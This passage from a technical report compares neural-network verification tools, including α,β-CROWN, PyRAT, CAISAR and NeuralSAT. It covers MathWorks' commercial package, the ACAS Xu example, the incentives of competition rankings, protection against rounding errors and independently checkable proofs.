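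Open verifiers can still depend on closed software. α,β-CROWN needs a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi on some problems, and CORA needs MATLAB.

### MathWorks and α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN now has some commercial support as well. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, offers a package that lets users run the verifier on PyTorch and ONNX networks, according to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. The package requires release R2026a or later. Oliver (2026), in *MathWorks Brings Trusted AI to Embedded Systems Development in MATLAB and Simulink*, reported that release in April. MathWorks' *AI Verification* presents the package alongside the company's own functions for computing output bounds, finding adversarial examples and detecting unfamiliar data.

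MathWorks demonstrates the package on ACAS Xu, as one step in an example that ends with deploying the networks. The user checks property 6, which requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. The result matches that of MathWorks' own verification method. An engineer can therefore compare two verifiers in MATLAB, much as CAISAR's users can compare several.

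The example also shows how much preparation a verifier may need. MathWorks copies 17 settings that Zhang's group chose for this benchmark. These settings are meant for the competition's version of the networks, but MathWorks' networks use physical units, so the example rescales the first and last layers and the input bounds before running α,β-CROWN. An engineer who forgot to convert the input bounds would check the wrong set of situations. CAISAR makes such conversions part of the specification, so a reviewer can see them.

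MathWorks' involvement weakens the argument that university tools have no long-term support, because the company has paying customers and so a reason to keep the interface working. But the package relies on the program that Zhang's group develops, and MathWorks doesn't promise to take it over if the group stops. The core library's open licence would make a takeover easier.

CEA-List has applied PyRAT to networks from its partners Airbus, Renault and Technip Energies. Two research programmes with partner companies use CAISAR, according to CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software*. α,β-CROWN is available to far more engineers, but the MathWorks pages name no manufacturer that has used it on a product.

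### Rankings and partners' needs

A doctoral student needs publications, and a faster verification method can lead to one. α,β-CROWN's competition description cites seven papers on its methods, from the original CROWN to later ways of tightening bounds and splitting problems. In 2025 the team added a technique that removes parts of the search space already known to be safe. It cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half on networks used to prove that a control system is stable. The team had also submitted a paper on this technique.

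Industrial partners often need work that is harder to publish. The PyRAT team had to support conversions between floating-point numbers and integers for Airbus, and reduce memory use for Confiance.ai. PyRAT can also record how long each layer takes to analyse and how many noise symbols it adds, which shows users where the analysis is slow or loses precision. These features don't necessarily improve a competition score. Alberti and colleagues also invite requests for particular network designs or properties, and are working with partners to connect verification to engineering requirements.

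Institute teams and university labs differ most clearly in how they protect against rounding errors. PyRAT's protection slows it down and earns no extra points in VNN-COMP. α,β-CROWN lets users choose 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but its team describes no comparable protection. Using 64-bit arithmetic makes harmful rounding errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. An engineer who needs a proof for a safety case therefore has a good reason to prefer PyRAT, provided it can finish the analysis on an ordinary processor.

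CEA-List also cares about rankings. It publicised PyRAT's second place in 2024 as recognition from the research community, and in 2026 it entered PyRAT on a machine with a GPU, where the tool's protection against rounding errors doesn't work. The GPU probably helped with large image networks, but the competition no longer tests the version of PyRAT that an aircraft manufacturer would most want to use.

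University teams also work on reliability and unusual networks. Zhang's group proposed the benchmark that tests verifiers for false proofs. α,β-CROWN handles recurrent networks, transformers and trigonometric functions, and in 2026 it took part in as many benchmarks as PyRAT. The number of wrong answers that year varied much more among university tools than between PyRAT and the best of them. PyRAT had none, α,β-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT had 94.

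University groups have also done much of the research on proofs that another program can check. In 2022, researchers including Katz proposed a way for verifiers to produce such proofs, and NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own method. Ladner and colleagues would like VNN-COMP to eventually require these proofs. If PyRAT could produce them, an authority could check its results without seeing the source code, and a manufacturer could recheck old proofs even if CEA-List stopped maintaining the tool.
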